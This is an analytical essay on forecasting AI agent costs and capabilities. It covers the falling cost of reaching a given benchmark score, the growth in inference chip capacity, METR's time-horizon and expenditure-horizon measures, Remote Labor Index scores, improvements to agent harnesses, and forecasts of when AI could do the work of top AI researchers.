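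Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, Epoch calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times over about three years. The cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

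OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at a cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost in this example fell more than 80-fold a year, much faster than average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fall fastest at first, by 75-fold a year when a model has just reached a score and by 4.7-fold a year two years later.

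Suppose a team needs k times as many tokens as a single agent and costs k times as much. If the cost of its result falls 13-fold a year, then after t years it is k / 13^t times what the single agent costs today. The two are equal when

t = ln k / ln 13

For a team that uses ten times as many tokens, t is 0.90 years, or about 11 months. The table also shows the wait at other rates. The slowest rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year on a set of benchmarks that includes software engineering.

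| Annual fall in cost | 4 times the tokens | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (newly reached scores) | 4 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold (Epoch's average) | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 5-fold (low estimate) | 10 months | 17 months | 34 months |

Anthropic's teams typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. If costs fall at the average rate, in about six months a team's results would cost what a single agent costs today. The formula applies whether the lower cost comes from a better single agent or a team of cheaper models.

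### Why agent tasks may get cheaper more slowly

None of Epoch's five benchmarks involves the long jobs that agents do with tools. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* comes a little closer, tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of accuracy on coding tasks, with five model calls per task. On one benchmark, three ways of fitting the same data give halving times of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.4 months. At the slowest rate, the cost falls 31-fold per year, and at the fastest, more than 3,000-fold, so the data don't establish a precise rate.

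Agents also spend money on things other than tokens. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most AI research runs by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If experiments are 80% of the cost and get no cheaper, a 13-fold fall in the cost of tokens reduces the total cost by only 18%.

The mix of tokens also matters. A model answering an exam question uses most of its tokens to reason, while a coding agent mostly rereads its history from the cache, which providers price separately. Part of the measured fall in price may come from companies accepting lower profit margins, which can't continue indefinitely. Training agents to use fewer tokens could speed up the fall, but the methods researchers have tried on coding agents cut token use by far less than a factor of 13.

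The 13-fold rate is a reasonable guess for short tasks with checkable answers. For long agent jobs, a 5-fold rate is the safer assumption, and a job that needs a lot of experiments or human review could take longer still.

### How many agents the chips can run

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch's Jason Li estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The estimate covers all AI chips sold to date. Their combined peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a more common measure of computing power, grew only 2.6-fold.

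According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of cached history and about 1,000 new tokens. This workload resembles a coding agent late in a session, so a chip's memory matters as well as its arithmetic speed. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 can serve as many requests as eight older H200s. The report puts growth in total capacity at 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2- to 5.1-fold.

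The index measures what the hardware could do with ideal software. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved about half its calculated throughput. The index also depends on the assumed workload. A team whose workers keep short histories needs less memory per agent, so the same chips could run more agents.

Epoch expects growth in total computing capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow toward 3.3-fold a year. Nvidia's next generation should be only about 2.2 times better than the GB300.

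Teams of agents can use up this growth quickly. If every task moved from a single agent to a team that uses four times as many tokens, the switch would use up ln 4 / ln 4.6 years of growth, or about 11 months. If the team used ten times as many tokens, the switch would use up 18 months.

Demand is already rising quickly without such a switch. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents' token use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose 14-fold in the six months to August 2026. More than 85% of those tokens came from the cache, so the load on the chips probably grew less than 14-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents,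 valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year at that pace would be a 4,096-fold increase, which the chips could not support.

Multiplying the two trends (13 × 4.6, or about 60) overstates the yearly growth in how much agent work the world can do. Newer chips are one reason for the fall in prices, so multiplying counts them twice. Lower profit margins also cut prices without adding any capacity.

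### Longer tasks cost more per hour

Many forecasts of agent capability start from the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve of success against task length for each model, using mostly software tasks.

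METR deliberately leaves out work that is easy to split up. A thousand separate one-hour problems, for example, don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many agents could do them in parallel. The time horizon therefore provides little evidence about the jobs where teams do best, such as broad web searches.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord also considers what the tasks cost. METR told Ord that it runs each model until performance levels off, without trying to save money, so its headline figures are close to the best each model can achieve. Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to calculate hourly cost, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the hours a human would need for the task.

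Each model has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, and longer tasks cost more per hour. That lowest cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An attempt therefore cost about $10 on the shorter task and $240 on the longer one, about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Since GPT-5 fails half the time on two-hour tasks, each success cost about $480, twice what the human would charge.

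Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest points. The evidence is limited because the chart has only a few models, the correlation is weak, and Ord suspects that METR's cost estimates for the OpenAI models were several times too high. Correcting them would lower GPT-5's costs at both lengths but leave the 25-fold ratio unchanged.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues, in response to Ord's work on these costs, that the burden may not last because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. If the 13-fold rate applied, GPT-5's $240 attempt would cost about $18 a year later. The two accounts can both be right, since tasks of any given length get cheaper while the longest tasks that agents can do at any given time remain expensive.

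In a July 2026 study, METR tried to find the budget at which humans become better value than agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six models work on a version that people had already heavily optimized and that trained in under 90 seconds.

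The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR says its harness was probably inefficient, but a cheaper one probably wouldn't raise the maximum improvement much.

According to METR, this happens because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, further spending achieves little, and running the agent twice doesn't double the gain. The same would apply to a team of copies of one model, unless working together let them find improvements that none would find alone. Newer models may do better. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which could be more cost-effective than either working alone.

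### Freelance projects without a price

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

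A 16.5-fold rise in the success rate is a large improvement on work that people paid for, but the scores don't include the cost of an attempt. The cost per acceptable project fell by a factor of 16.5 if attempts cost the same in both years, and didn't fall at all if the newer attempts cost 16.5 times as much.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as its Opus 5.5 for new input and output, while cached input costs the same for both. If both models used the same number of tokens per project, Fable would cost at most about twice as much per attempt and succeed about twice as often, so its cost per acceptable project would be roughly equal to Opus's or lower.

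A client also has to check the work. At a 2.5% success rate, someone would review an average of 40 projects for each acceptable one, compared with 2.4 at 41.3%. The higher rate saves review work even if the agents themselves got no cheaper.

### How forecasters treat teams

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to rely heavily on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains two weaknesses of that approach. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company replace its human software engineers, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upward. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

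Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes growth over the shorter range a poor guide to later growth. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

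The AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from a METR estimate that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation across METR's range gives AI speedups of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

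They then use several methods to predict when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup per point on an index of benchmarks | July or December 2027 |
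| Simple model by Tom Davidson | during 2027 |
| The group's full model, matched to the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The four methods that extend a trend have no separate term for the size of a team or the tokens it uses. This is sensible because, if Anthropic's researchers already use teams of agents, the measured speedup includes whatever the teams contribute, and a separate term would count it twice.

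But leaving out tokens hides a possible limit. If the speedup depends on each researcher using many more tokens every month, chips could become a constraint before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether computing capacity is a bottleneck.

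Other forecasters are more cautious. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks. The length of the tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

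Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This matters for teams of agents because extra attempts help most when something can identify the good ones, as Lean could for the Fermat proofs. No program can do this for a research plan.

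### Better harnesses as a source of progress

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that future progress will depend as much on the harness as on stronger models. Gu writes an agent's performance on a long task as

P = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G)

where R is the model's reasoning, M its memory, C how the harness chooses what goes into the context, S how it picks tools and workers, O the control loop, and G the checks on the agent's actions. Better models improve R, and better harnesses improve the other five. Gu acknowledges that Φ has no known formula and that the factors overlap, so this is a list of things to improve and can't predict how much any of them would help.

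There is good evidence that harnesses matter. Cursor's teams did much better with a new harness and the same models, and a single Kimi K2.5 agent gained 14.3 points on BrowseComp when its harness let it discard old history. It is harder to treat harnesses as a separate trend, because their gains may overlap with gains from training. For Li and colleagues' smallest coding model, changing the harness alone added 6.7 points and HERO training alone added 7.2, but together they added 10.2 rather than 13.9, probably because they partly fix the same problems. A forecaster who added separate trends for models and harnesses would overestimate the combined gain here. Benchmark trends also already include harness improvements, since each new model runs in the harnesses available at the time. Measuring the harness's own contribution would require running old models in new harnesses each year.

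### Organizational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. METR's latest results support the existence of this gap.

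Kapoor and colleagues' forecast differs partly because it concerns the whole economy, while the AI Futures Project predicts what AI could do inside a few companies that are eager to use it. A hospital may take years to change its procedures even if a capable agent costs almost nothing. The argument for slow adoption is weaker for self-contained work, because a client can buy a logo or a data analysis from an agent without reorganizing anything. It is also weaker for AI research at the leading companies, where the engineers who build the agents are among their heaviest users.

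### Inputs that the evidence supports

Chip capacity is the best-supported input for a forecast of about a year. Sales data constrain it, Epoch gives a range, and there are clear reasons to expect 3- to 5-fold growth. Falling prices are well established for short, checkable tasks, but for agent work a forecaster should assume a wide range of price declines, perhaps 5- to 13-fold a year, and apply it only to token costs.

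The extra tokens a team uses are easy to measure for a particular system and should be included in any forecast of cost or volume. No study provides a general figure for how much a team improves results. Kim and colleagues' formula explains too little of the variation, and the 45% rule is too uncertain to base a forecast on. To forecast the best result at any price, it is better to use scores that teams have achieved on similar work than to add a bonus to a single agent's score.

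METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is the most direct evidence on AI research, but it covers one company, and much of the analysis is secret. Whether the speedup is 1.2-fold or 2.4-fold changes the forecast considerably. The 2027 dates are plausible but less certain than the agreement among the methods suggests, because several of the methods depend on the same estimate.

The most useful missing figure is the cost per acceptable result on a fixed set of long tasks, measured every few months for both single agents and teams. The Remote Labor Index could provide it if developers published the cost of each attempt along with their scores.
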